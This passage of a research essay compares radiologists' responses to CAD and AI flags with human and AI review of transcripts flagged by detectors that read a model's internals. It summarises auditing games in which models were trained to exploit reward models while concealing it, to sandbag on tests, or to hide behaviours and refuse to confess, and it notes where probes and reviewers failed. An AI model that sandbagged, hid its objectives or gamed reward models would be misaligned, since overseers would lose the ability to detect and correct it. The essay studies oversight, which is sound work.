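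A company might measure a detector's misses by having reviewers check a random sample of unflagged transcripts. If the Polish result does reflect a change in habits, reviewers who spend most of their time on flagged passages might search those transcripts less thoroughly, and the company would then underestimate how much the detector was missing. This inference rests on one disputed study of a different task.

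### Money and blame

Paying people to be accurate seems to make little difference. Agarwal and colleagues offered some radiologists a $120 bonus, which they were more likely to receive the closer their estimates were to the experts'. The AI's effects did not differ significantly between those who could earn the bonus and those who couldn't. Effort was probably not the main problem, since radiologists who try hard can still combine two opinions badly.

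Blame differs from other incentives because it can fall more heavily on one kind of mistake. In a 2025 experiment led by Michael Bernstein of Brown University, mock jurors judged a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. They sided against the radiologist more often when an AI had found the abnormality than when the AI had also missed it.

A radiologist who expects this has a reason to recall a flagged patient even when she thinks the flag is wrong. She also has less to fear from missing something the AI didn't flag. Fear of blame could encourage both errors of automation bias. But mock jurors reading a short description aren't a real jury, and their answers don't show how radiologists behave. Radiologists dismissed nearly all the marks made by older CAD despite the risk of a lawsuit, perhaps because they couldn't have recalled every woman whose mammogram was marked.

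Agarwal and colleagues considered whether fear of liability made their radiologists willing to raise a probability after seeing the AI's but unwilling to lower it. It did not. The radiologists lowered their estimates when the AI was confident that a finding was absent. But the cases were old and nobody could sue over them, so the result doesn't rule out such an effect in a clinic.

### The people who review transcripts

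No published study appears to have measured how transcript reviewers' skill, training or incentives affect their response to flags. The reviewers are also more varied than radiologists. They include AI researchers, staff who investigate customers' accounts, and customers deciding whether to approve an action that a program has just interrupted. Knowing the particular task may matter more than years of experience, as with the "guilt and shame" flag.

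Some reviewers are AI models, and skill may not protect them from accepting false findings either. Roy, Rashid and Mia (2026), in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*, gave four Claude models radiology questions and then a false finding that contradicted the correct answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 was more accurate than Claude Opus 5 before seeing the false finding, but when the finding came from a software tool, Haiku abandoned its correct answer in 15 of 18 cases, compared with one of 13 for Opus. When the researchers presented the finding as a radiologist's opinion, Opus abandoned its correct answer in 10 of 13 cases. The study was small, and the opinion was also presented in a different format, so the radiologist's authority may not explain the increase.

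Human reviewers may get less feedback than De Boo's readers did, because they have no equivalent of a biopsy to confirm whether a model intended to cheat. Pesapane advises trainee radiologists to write a one-line note whenever they overrule the AI or defer to it over their own judgment, so that after a year they can see where it fails. Reviewers could keep a similar record, but it would show the detector's errors only where someone later established what had happened.

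The costs of each mistake are easier to reason about. A reviewer who minimised her own expected cost would escalate a transcript, meaning pass it on for further investigation, whenever the chance of misconduct exceeded:

cost of a needless escalation / (cost of a needless escalation + cost of a wrong dismissal)

If a wrong dismissal would hurt her 50 times as much as a needless escalation, she does better to escalate any transcript with more than a 1/51, or about 2%, chance of being bad. In the earlier example with a false-flag rate of 0.01%, about 8% of flagged transcripts were bad, so she could justify escalating all of them without reading any. With a false-flag rate of 1%, fewer than one in 1,000 was bad, so she would need to find further evidence in a transcript before escalating it.

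If both mistakes are equally bad for her, the threshold rises to 50%. It could be higher for a customer who wants the job finished, or for an employee whose report would delay the release of a new model. A company that records dismissed flags and blames people for the ones they were wrong to dismiss would lower the threshold. Predicting how reviewers will respond to a detector requires knowing which of these pressures they work under, and companies have published little about that.

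## Which ways of working with a detector have done better?

A company may not be able to change how skilled its reviewers are, but it can decide when they see a flag and which cases they read. Breast screening programmes have faced the same choices. Some radiologists see the software's marks from the start, and others see them only after reading unaided. Some programmes use the software as a separate second reader, and others use it to sort mammograms by risk so that the most suspicious get more attention. The best results so far come from a Swedish trial that sorted mammograms by risk, but the trial also changed several other things.

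### Marks before or after the first look

With older CAD, radiologists were supposed to read the images first and see the marks afterwards. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) compared this with showing the marks from the start. Twenty volunteers with no training in mammography searched 1,000 images under each arrangement, and 100 of the images contained a cancer. Of those 100 images, 60 had a red box around the cancer, 20 had one in the wrong place and 20 had none.

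Volunteers missed 21% of the cancers when they answered first, then saw the boxes and answered again. They missed 29% when the boxes were there from the start. False alarms did not differ significantly.

The gain came from images with a box in the wrong place. Reading first made no significant difference when the aid failed to mark anything on an image with a cancer. Volunteers also missed slightly more of the correctly marked cancers when they read first (11% instead of 6%), perhaps because they were reluctant to change an answer they had already given.

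Kunar recorded whether volunteers reported a cancer but not where they saw it, so someone who switched from "no" to "yes" because of a misplaced box would have counted as finding the cancer. This probably doesn't explain the gain. Misplaced boxes caused about as many false alarms on healthy images under both arrangements, so they should have caused about as many lucky correct answers too.

Reading the image before seeing the CAD marks has a possible drawback. In an eye-tracking study that Kunar cites, people who knew marks were coming searched less of the image beforehand than people who had no CAD. Kunar's own result doesn't contradict this, because both of the arrangements Kunar compared included marks.

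In another of Kunar's experiments, volunteers could choose whether to see the boxes after their first answer. They asked to see them on 34% of images, and were not significantly more likely to ask when the image contained a cancer. They missed more cancers than when the boxes appeared automatically (32% compared with 26%), but raised fewer false alarms (17% compared with 30%).

A stricter way of hiding marks also had some success. AuntMinnie's *Initially hiding CAD findings could improve mammography* describes an experiment led by Trafton Drew of the University of Utah, in which 31 students looked for a letter T among Ls. The software showed its assessment of a spot only after a student clicked on it. When 10% of images contained a T, students did slightly better with this aid than without it, and the software's misses no longer caused them to miss more Ts. When half the images contained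 a T, the aid made no difference. This kind of aid can help people judge a spot they already suspect, but it can't show them one they have overlooked.

Both experiments used students looking for targets that were easy to recognise once found, so they are weak evidence about radiologists, but they suggest that the timing of a mark can matter even when its accuracy stays the same.

### A machine that reads separately

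Radiologists can't rely on a detector's marks if they never see them. In ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish trial with 55,581 women, two radiologists and an AI each assessed every mammogram. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the radiologists did not see the AI's results, and any mammogram that the AI scored above a set threshold went to a consensus conference, even if neither radiologist had flagged it.

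Two radiologists and the AI all assessed the same women, so the researchers could compare combinations of readers directly. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, reports that one radiologist and the AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists (95% confidence interval 0% to 9%). The AI alone found about as many as the two radiologists, with a ratio of 0.98 (0.93 to 1.04). It worked alone only in the first reading, though, because people at the conference still decided whom to recall, and they could see what the AI had found.

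Keeping the AI's results from the radiologists protects their first judgement, but the conference still limits what a separate machine reader can add, because people there can discount its findings. The panel described earlier did so, apparently in this same trial.

### The Swedish trial of sorting by risk

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) randomly assigned 105,934 women at four Swedish sites to AI-supported screening or ordinary double reading. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes how the trial worked.

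The AI scored each mammogram in its group from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each mammogram scored 1 to 9, and two read each one scored 10 (7.2% of the total). The radiologists could see the score throughout. For scores of 8 and above, the AI also marked suspicious places, but the radiologists were supposed to turn these marks on only at the end of the reading. For the 1% or so with the highest scores, they were told to recall the woman unless the finding was obviously a false alarm.

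Hernström and colleagues reported the results of the screening itself. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, added two years of follow-up, which gave the number of interval cancers:

| | AI-supported | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
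| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Healthy women recalled | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The radiologists did 44.2% less reading and found 29% more cancers per 1,000 women (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%). They recalled 83 more women, and 76 more of those recalled had cancer. Older CAD had led to from about 20 to well over 100 extra false recalls for each extra cancer found.

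The radiologists recalled only 38.9% of the women with the highest AI scores, despite the instruction to recall nearly all of them.

Interval cancers, the trial's main outcome, occurred in 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI (1.23 to 1.92) and 1.76 without it (1.42 to 2.15), a ratio of 0.88 (0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance to accept the new method if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%, and they narrowly could. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) reported a 12% reduction, but a difference of 11 cancers could easily be chance. The trial showed that interval cancers did not rise much when radiologists did little more than half the reading, but it did not show that they fell.

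The statistically significant rise in sensitivity (p = 0.031) is also hard to interpret. Screening found 338 of the 420 known cancers in the AI group and 262 of the 355 in the group without AI. Random assignment should have given the two groups nearly the same number of cancers, but doctors diagnosed 65 more in the AI group. Some of this excess may be chance. The rest must be cancers that would not otherwise have been diagnosed within two years, and finding those raises sensitivity without preventing any interval cancers.

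Finding such a cancer early helps a woman if it would have grown, but harms her if it would never have caused trouble. The types of cancer found are fairly encouraging, since 53 of the 76 extra cancers were invasive and the number of low-grade DCIS cases did not rise. The next screening round should give better evidence, because if the AI led to earlier diagnosis of growing cancers, fewer should remain to be found in its group.

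The gain also seems to have increased during the trial. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives detection rates for the first 80,033 women of 6.1 per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without. Subtracting those women's results from the final totals leaves roughly 7 per 1,000 with AI and 4.5 without for the last 26,000 women. Hernström and colleagues suggest the radiologists had got used to the AI and perhaps come to trust it more. But that can't explain why the rate fell in the group without AI, so part of the change is probably chance.

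### When radiologists could choose

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women at 12 sites in Germany. The AI tagged about 57% of mammograms "normal" before anyone read them. For the most suspicious 1.5%, it showed an alert only if the radiologist had judged the mammogram normal. The alert marked the suspicious area and prompted her to reconsider. The AI showed no message for the rest.

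After statistical adjustment, screening with AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (5.7% to 30.8%). The recall rate was nearly the same. More than half of the extra cancers were DCIS, so overdiagnosis is more of a concern here than in the Swedish trial.

The adjustment matters a lot because radiologists chose for each mammogram whether to use the AI. They could see the "normal" tags in their worklists before choosing, and some read the tagged mammograms in the AI viewer and the rest in their usual software. This left more of the likely cancers in the comparison group. Before adjustment, the rates were 6.4 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 6.0 without, and the AI group had more recalls (44.5 per 1,000 compared with 38.4). Eisemann and colleagues changed their analysis plan when they learned of this habit, and they tested the new method on simulated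 data. Their correction is reasonable, but their result depends on it, and a randomised trial would not have needed it.

The late alerts were much more accurate than older CAD's marks. Radiologists saw 2,233 of them, about one for every 117 women, and 204 (9%) led to a cancer diagnosis, compared with less than 1% in the earlier example of older CAD. Eisemann and colleagues write that these cancers would otherwise have been missed. That is probably overstated, because each woman had a second reader who might have found some of the cancers, and a radiologist who expects an alert may read less carefully beforehand.

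The "normal" tags may have led radiologists to miss some cancers. In the AI group, radiologists found 20 cancers among 154,891 mammograms that the AI classified as normal, or 0.13 per 1,000. In the comparison group, where nobody used the AI viewer for the final report, they found 25 among 107,164 such mammograms, or 0.23 per 1,000. Radiologists in the AI group spent a median of 16 seconds on tagged mammograms and 30 seconds on those with no message, so they may have searched the tagged ones too quickly. But they also recalled slightly more of the tagged women than the comparison group did, and false reassurance would have lowered recalls. With only 45 cancers and self-selected groups, the difference in detection may be due to chance or to differences between the groups.

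### Why the results improved

Fenton's and Lehman's studies found little or no benefit from older CAD. Later studies may have found more because the detectors improved. ScreenTrustCAD supports this, since its AI found about as many cancers as two radiologists. So does AI-STREAM, a prospective study in South Korea. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, AI support in that study raised cancer detection from 5.01 to 5.70 per 1,000 with no significant change in recalls. One radiologist reads each mammogram in South Korea, so sending risky cases to a second reader can't explain the gain.

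Radiologists also see fewer false marks, so they can take each mark more seriously. The ImageChecker marked 64% of normal mammograms, whereas the German radiologists saw an alert for fewer than 1% of women. In the Swedish trial, only mammograms that scored 8 or more had marks, which should be about three in ten.

Sorting by risk may also improve radiologists' judgments. Hernström and colleagues showed radiologists the scores to create a "beneficial bias". Cancer is much more common among cases with high scores, so seeing a high score should weaken the prevalence effect. Seeing a low score should make a radiologist less likely to recall a healthy woman. The trial's results are consistent with this, but one would also expect them from a good detector without any sorting.

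The Swedish trial compared AI with two radiologists, while the American studies mostly compared CAD with one. The second radiologist should have made a gain harder to achieve, so an easier comparison doesn't explain the Swedish gain. The British trial also used double reading as its comparison, and it found no such gain with older CAD. But Swedish radiologists recall very few women (1.9% in the group without AI), so they may have left more cancers for software to find than American radiologists would.

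The Swedish trial can't separate these explanations because every woman in the AI group had her scan read with the score, the marks, the instruction about the highest scores and, if she needed one, the extra reader. To show which parts matter, a trial would need more groups, such as one with marks but no scores and another with scores but no marks. Comparing different trials doesn't show this either, because they also used different software in different countries. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* calculates a combined result for MASAI, ScreenTrustCAD and AI-STREAM but advises against using it because the three trials were designed to answer different questions.

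A trial with several such groups would have to be very large. England launched one in November 2026 that is set to involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

### An aid that stays silent when unsure

If wrong advice does harm, a system could withhold advice that is likely to be wrong. Engineers call this selective prediction. They usually estimate its benefit by assuming that people who get no advice decide as well as they would have without the system.

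In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption on 259 American clinicians. Each reviewed about nine cases of patients who were short of breath and decided whether to treat them for pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. The first three cases came without AI. For the other six, half the clinicians saw all of an AI's predictions, and the other half saw "the model defers to you" in place of the wrong ones.

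| Where the AI was usually wrong | No AI | Wrong advice shown | Advice withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the wrong advice removed nearly all of the extra unneeded treatments but none of the extra misses. When the AI gave no prediction for a disease, clinicians may have taken that as a sign that the patient didn't have it, even though they had to confirm beforehand that it didn't mean that. They could also see the AI's predictions for the other diseases, which may have distracted them.

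Every clinician did the cases without AI first, so tiredness could explain part of the rise in misses. It can't explain why the two randomly assigned groups that had AI missed treatments equally often. With AI, the miss rate rose by only two percentage points among clinicians who had used such tools before, compared with 13 points among the others. This might mean that people learn what the lack of a flag means, but the experienced group also included more doctors and fewer nurse practitioners.

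A real system would probably do worse. Jabbour and colleagues used the known diagnoses to decide what to hide, so they could hide every wrong prediction. A real system has to estimate which of its predictions are wrong, and it will show some wrong ones with high confidence.

The meaning of a missing mark depends on what else the system reports. With older CAD, the absence of a mark was a reason to relax. The German AI also gave no label when its result was uncertain, but it had already tagged the lowest-risk mammograms as "normal". Among those without a "normal" tag, radiologists using the AI found about 16 cancers per 1,000, over 100 times the rate among the tagged ones, so a radiologist who saw no tag had a reason to look harder.

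### The same arrangements for transcripts

Applying these arrangements to transcripts is an inference from radiology, and the evidence behind them varies:

| For transcripts | Evidence from radiology |
|---|---|
| Read before seeing the flag | Experiments with students |
| Use two independent reviewers | Long experience of double reading; ScreenTrustCAD for one person and a machine |
| Sort by score | MASAI, as part of a package |
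| Check random unflagged cases | No trial; programmes count interval cancers instead |
| Plant known cases | Shown to measure misses, not to reduce them |
| Re-test after every update | Experience in clinics |

Reading before seeing the flag is hard to arrange when reviewers receive only flagged transcripts, because they already know that something set off the detector. A company could mix in some unflagged transcripts and reveal the label and highlighted passage only after the reviewer has recorded a first judgement. The Swedish radiologists saw the overall score at once and the marks later. A reviewer could similarly know that a transcript came from the riskiest group before seeing the words "strategic manipulation".

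Two reviewers help most when their mistakes are independent. If each misses 30% of bad transcripts and their misses are unrelated, only 9% will get past both. If the second reviewer misses 60% of those the first missed, because the same transcripts are hard for everyone, 18% will get past both. One of the two could be an AI model, but it shouldn't see the other's verdict. The Claude models studied by Roy and colleagues sometimes abandoned a correct answer after seeing a false finding, and their written explanations almost never mentioned the disagreement, so a company couldn't rely on reading them to catch the problem.

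Sorting transcripts by score lets a company assign a second reviewer to the most suspicious ones. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 flagged transcripts are bad, and that the 100 with the highest scores include 15 of the 20. If one reviewer reads everything and misses 30% of the bad transcripts, she catches 14. If two people independently read the top 100, one reads the next 400, which contain four bad transcripts, and nobody reads the rest, they catch between 16 and 17 with 600 readings instead of 1,000. These numbers are invented, and the advantage disappears if the score ranks transcripts badly. The probe cascades described earlier work differently, because they send the least certain cases for a second opinion. Given Patterson and Kunar's results, the tool shouldn't label low-scoring transcripts as safe.

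Someone still has to check what the detector passes over. Screening programmes eventually learn about many of their misses because the cancers grow and cause symptoms, but misconduct in an unread transcript may never be discovered. If reviewers read a random sample of n unflagged transcripts and correctly find nothing wrong, they can be 95% confident that the true rate of bad ones is below about 3/n. After 300 transcripts, that means below 1%, which could still leave almost 10,000 bad ones in a million. Ruling out a rate above one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 transcripts, so random checks are useful mainly for finding common failures. Reviewers could find more bad transcripts by taking extra samples from just below the detector's threshold, but they would have to allow for this when estimating the overall rate.

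Planted cases measure misses more efficiently, because the company knows the answer for each one. The estimate is still rough unless many cases are planted. With the 50 cancers that Evans and colleagues planted, the 95% confidence interval around the 30% miss rate runs from about 18% to 45%. The company should add its planted transcripts at the start of the process to see whether the detector, an automatic filter or a person misses them. The planted transcripts also need realistic activations. If someone writes a transcript of cheating and has the model read it, the activations come from a model reading about cheating, and a detector may respond differently when a model actually cheats. Training a copy of the model to misbehave might produce better test cases, although its activations could be unusual too.

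Re-testing matters because a threshold that worked on old data can fail on new data. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a test of Google's mammography AI in the NHS. The AI did well on 115,973 past mammograms, but the data from live cases at 12 sites differed enough that the researchers had to recalibrate the threshold. The same could happen to a probe after a model update. The company would need to run known good and bad cases through the new model and measure again how many of the bad ones the probe catches. Resetting the threshold so that the probe again flags 1% of transcripts would not be enough, because a probe that had stopped working could still flag 1%.

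## What happened when people and AI agents were given tools that read internals?

A company can measure how many bad transcripts its reviewers miss by planting some. Researchers have also planted flaws in whole models to learn which tools help investigators most. In these auditing games, one group trains a language model to have a hidden flaw, and another group tries to find it without knowing how the model was trained. Depending on the rules, the investigators may question the model, search its training data or read its activations.

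Like a reader study, an auditing game has known answers, so researchers can use it to compare investigators who have a tool with those who don't. But a game with human teams may produce only a handful of judgements, compared with thousands in a reader study. The task is also much more open than deciding whether a mammogram shows cancer, because an auditor may have to guess what kind of flaw to look for and invent a way to expose it. Auditors also know that someone has probably planted a flaw, so the games can't show how people cope with a long run of harmless cases.

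### Four teams and a hidden objective

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran an auditing game with a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that they had trained to exploit reward models, which are separate models that score answers during training. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the training texts included documents about an invented Oxford paper listing 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share, such as one for chocolate in recipes. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal that it was doing so. An auditor might soon notice the chocolate, but the task was to discover why the model added it.

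*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams in the game succeeded. Those three could examine the model's weights and training data, and they used sparse autoencoders among other methods. The fourth team could only send the model messages. Because it lacked both the internals and the data, the game can't show how much the internals contributed. The data may have mattered more, since Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that earlier successes on this model depended crucially on access to the training data.

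### The signal that the team didn't trust

A harder game included harmless models as well as flawed ones. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested whether people can detect sandbagging, in which a model hides its abilities during tests. A red team prepared two sandbagging models and three harmless ones, and gave some of them odd habits to confuse the investigators. A blue team of three or four people had 160 person-hours to investigate. It could read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes for deception. In a second phase it had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models.

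| Model | What the red team had made | Blue team's confidence in sandbagging, phase one | Phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged only on hacking challenges | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless, overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless, sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless, a small model padded to look large | 95% | 95% |

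The blue team classified one of the five models correctly in the first phase and two in the second. It would have got three right by calling all five harmless. Its confidence was probably somewhat exaggerated, because winning required at least 90% confidence on every sandbagging model.

The probes had given Cedar high deception scores on many tasks, and no other model scored high so consistently. Yet the blue team reported after the first phase that Cedar was the only model fit to deploy.

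The team had reasons to distrust the probes. The probes also responded to double negatives in Baobab and Oak, as the red team had hoped. Maple's scores looked high only because the team had compared them with too few harmless conversations. On Oak, the probe's scores didn't rise when the team told the model to underperform, so the team rightly discarded that probe. But the team had no way to be sure that the probe on Cedar was measuring deception.

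Radiologists also dismissed correct CAD marks, but they could look at the marked place and judge it. The blue team had a score and nothing comparable to inspect. Taylor and colleagues found afterwards that looking more closely at which words set off the probes could have raised confidence in some of the probes. One team's response to one set of probes is weak evidence about reviewers in general, but it suggests that people can dismiss a correct flag because they can't check it.

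Yew shows how expectations can produce a false accusation. It was a copy of the small model the team already had as a harmless reference, with extra layers that did nothing. Because Yew looked larger, the team expected it to be more capable and found its ordinary failures suspicious. Knowing that some models were sandbagging may have added to their suspicion. In the mammography experiment by Evans and colleagues, radiologists also tended to raise more false alarms when half the cases showed cancer.

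The team exposed Cedar by training it, not by reading its activations. In the second phase, the team trained every model except Yew, which it had no time for, on a single correct answer to a test and checked whether the model's score on the whole test jumped. Cedar's score rose sharply. Oak's would have too on the hacking challenges, but the team ran out of time to test it on them. The method can raise false suspicion. Baobab had nothing to hide, but its score on one test rose by ten percentage points.

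Nobody used sparse autoencoders during the game, because training one for each model would have taken too long. Afterwards, Taylor and colleagues applied ready-made ones to Cedar and Oak, already knowing that both were sandbagging. They found active features with labels about programming errors, hedging and refusal, which an investigator might have taken as a clue. But when they ran the same tests on the original model the red team had made Cedar and Oak from, the most active feature had a label about refusing an unethical request, although the model hadn't refused anything. An investigator could easily have taken that for sandbagging too. Taylor and colleagues remain "largely divided" on how much the autoencoders would have helped.

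### Showing people more of the model

Experiments with more participants have used simpler tools. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) asked 3,800 people across four experiments to estimate apartment prices with a model's help. Some saw only the model's prediction, while others also saw its formula, including how much each square foot or bathroom added to the price. The model and its predictions were the same for both groups.

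People who saw a model's simple formula were better at guessing its predictions, but they did not follow those predictions more closely when they were right. When the model greatly overpriced apartments with an odd layout, such as more bathrooms than bedrooms, people who could see the formula corrected the price less than people who couldn't.

The researchers suspected that people overlooked the strange layout because the formula gave them too much to look at. Two of their experiments support this. People seemed to correct the model better when they made their own estimate before seeing the model, although this comparison was between separate experiments. And when a message pointed out that an apartment was unusual, showing the formula did essentially no harm.

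Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues found in 2020 that data scientists also over-trusted visual explanations of machine-learning models, and that few could accurately describe what the charts showed.

Researchers have since begun to show people the activations of language models. In *Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025), 80 people wrote instructions for a chatbot that would offer emotional support. Some of them, chosen at random, saw a chart predicting traits such as empathy, flattery and toxicity from the model's activations. The chart increased their trust in the chatbot, but they did not revise their instructions more often than the others did.

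The researchers also report that participants misjudged 11 of 15 traits, and cite this as a reason to provide such charts. But they compared participants' judgements with the chart's scores, not with what the chatbots later did. In an earlier check, the score for making things up had followed the intended level of the trait only weakly. The extra trust may therefore have been unjustified.

In *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026), five doctoral students used a feature browser to study a program that sorts news articles. Several wanted to read the whole article, because the highlighted snippet didn't always show why a feature had activated. The pilot had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the features helped the students understand the program.

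### The nearest experiment to a flagged transcript

No study published in 2026 appears to have asked people to judge the same transcripts with and without flags from a model's internals. The closest is a small Japanese experiment whose flags came from a model reading text. In *The Performance-Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization*, Kamei, Sakata and colleagues (2026) gave 12 people AI-written answers about an invented company, some with planted errors, and then a short quiz on the facts. Participants could check an answer against the source documents, but had only five minutes for each.

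| What people saw | Quiz questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| The answer alone | 78.1% |
| Doubtful sentences highlighted | 84.4% |
| Different colours for contradicted and unsupported sentences | 87.5% |
| The same colours with a written explanation | 86.9% |

All three kinds of flag helped. Adding written explanations did not measurably improve results further, although participants tended to rank that version as the most useful. Participants opened the source documents about nine times per 20 answers with explanations, compared with 12 times with colours alone. That difference could be due to chance, but some participants said the explanations let them answer immediately, so the explanations may have replaced some of the checking they were supposed to guide.

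These flags were far more accurate than those from older CAD systems. The detector, GPT-5, flagged all 104 faulty sentences and only 19 of the 501 sound ones, so about 85% of its flags were right. GPT-5 had also written the material, which may have made the errors easier for it to find. The result is good evidence that accurate flags can help people check text, but little evidence of what happens when nearly every flag is false.

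Kamei and colleagues also tested a less reliable detector by reversing the labels on 10 of another 20 answers. People scored 78.6% on those 10 and 90.0% on the 10 with normal labels. They had scored 78.1% with no highlights, so the wrong labels may have cancelled the benefit of flagging without making people do worse than they would have alone. But these were different answers, and everyone saw them last, so harder questions or tiredness could have affected the scores.

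People may not notice when they have checked too little. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw AI agents that wrote code. The participants ran tests and inspected the results, but often failed to produce the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, even though they found the defects much more often on some than on others.

Looking into a case can strengthen a wrong belief. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) had people research an AI's answers online, and the participants became more confident in those answers, even the wrong ones. In a separate experiment with 192 people, some read the AI's arguments for both possible answers before discussing the question with it. This improved their accuracy when the AI's own answer was wrong, but gave no overall advantage.

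A transcript tool could use the same idea by showing an innocent explanation beside each flag. That might keep people from accepting false flags, but it could also lead them to dismiss correct ones. Neither study used flags, so this is only a suggestion for an experiment.

### AI agents as the investigators

Human teams can't replay an auditing game once they know the answer, but researchers can restart an AI agent as often as they like. Testing agents therefore gives much more data, although people might use the same tools differently.

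Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests. They also trained the models not to confess. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools and then made ten guesses. It succeeded if any guess was right.

| Tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation only | 35.5% |
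| Conversation plus text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Conversation plus writing the user's next message, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Conversation plus forced openings to answers, with a helper model | 51.6% |

The last three are black-box tools, which use only the model's inputs and outputs. The helper model writes many prompts, tries them all and gives the agent the results. Without the helper, the same three techniques did no better than ordinary conversation.

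White-box tools, which read or change activations, helped less. On models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, they raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%, but only when the models had the weaker of two kinds of training against confession. When the models had the stronger kind, the agents did slightly worse with white-box tools than without them. Sparse autoencoders helped little on any type of model.

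The tools did help in particular cases. On one model whose hidden behaviour was scepticism about AI regulation, the agent succeeded in one of 16 runs with conversation alone and in eight of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, whose features directed it towards AI policy. Other tools did better on the same model, with up to 15 successes.

Sheshadri and colleagues call the difference between what a tool reveals and what an agent achieves with it the "tool-to-agent gap". One of their models cheated on programming problems by hard-coding the expected test answers. The sparse autoencoder found features about the input and output formats of competitive programming, a good clue, but the agents kept asking general questions about code. Some tools also drew agents away from useful work. Agents that read summaries of earlier test conversations questioned the model about a third as often as agents without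 them, and missed behaviours that ordinary questioning would have found. People who expect CAD marks also seem to search less of an image, though the causes may be quite different.

All 56 models in the benchmark are flawed, and the agent can make nine wrong guesses without penalty. The benchmark therefore measures something like sensitivity but barely measures false accusations, which did so much damage in the sandbagging game.

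### Better results from written descriptions

Natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in sentences, have done better. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave agents the reward-exploiting model from the game run by Marks and colleagues. Earlier agents had succeeded with a sparse autoencoder whose training data included the documents about the invented Oxford paper, but failed with one trained without them. The first autoencoder may have been little more than a complicated way to search for incriminating documents.

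The new agents, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, could find the root cause using only conversation and the written descriptions. An agent might ask for a recipe, notice chocolate in it, and read a description that connected the chocolate to known biases of reward models. Sparse autoencoders revealed a feature for chocolate in recipes but not the idea that explained it, and they did not reliably improve the agents' results under any conditions.

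Written descriptions helped agents that could search all the training data, but not those that could search only the early part containing the Oxford documents. Those agents usually found the documents almost at once, and the descriptions were nearly a distraction. The descriptions also didn't help agents find many more of the model's individual quirks.

The test also somewhat favoured the new tool. The researchers read activations from a layer where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias. When they used a later layer, the descriptions mentioned particular biases but not reward models. Auditors of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know in advance which layer to choose. The researchers had also changed the grading rules to give credit for evidence from internals. That seems fair, since the old rules undervalued such evidence, but it makes the results harder to compare with those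 of earlier agents.

### Flaws that nobody planted

A planted flaw may be easier to read from activations than one that arises on its own. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) therefore studied odd behaviour that models already showed. In one case, Google's Gemma model misdescribed the output of a short random-number function in 26 of 30 answers. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30.

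An AI agent read the original conversation and had to predict whether a change like this would alter the behaviour. Some agents could also use sparse autoencoders, natural language autoencoders or activation oracles (models trained to answer questions about activations). None of these tools improved the predictions. This held for two models under study and for agents from three companies. A night of automatic adjustments to the prompts and settings didn't change the result.

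Activation oracles had looked promising on their own. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), they recovered 21% of the secrets in a test called Taboo, while the best rival interpretability tool recovered 4%. But they were answering questions about secrets researchers had planted, whereas Karvonen's agents had to work out what caused a behaviour.

The tools improved some of the agents' answers in that experiment, but in other cases they missed the relevant information or misled the agents, and the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. The written descriptions usually included both the part of the prompt that mattered and the behaviour it produced. They explicitly identified one as the cause of the other for only 0.6% of the changes that had a real effect, so the agents had to guess at the connection.

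## Where does the comparison with radiology fail?

Few experiments have given people or AI agents a view of a model's internals, so most predictions about reviewers still have to come from radiology. Those predictions could be too optimistic where a reviewer's task is harder than a radiologist's, and too pessimistic where it is easier.

### What the two jobs share

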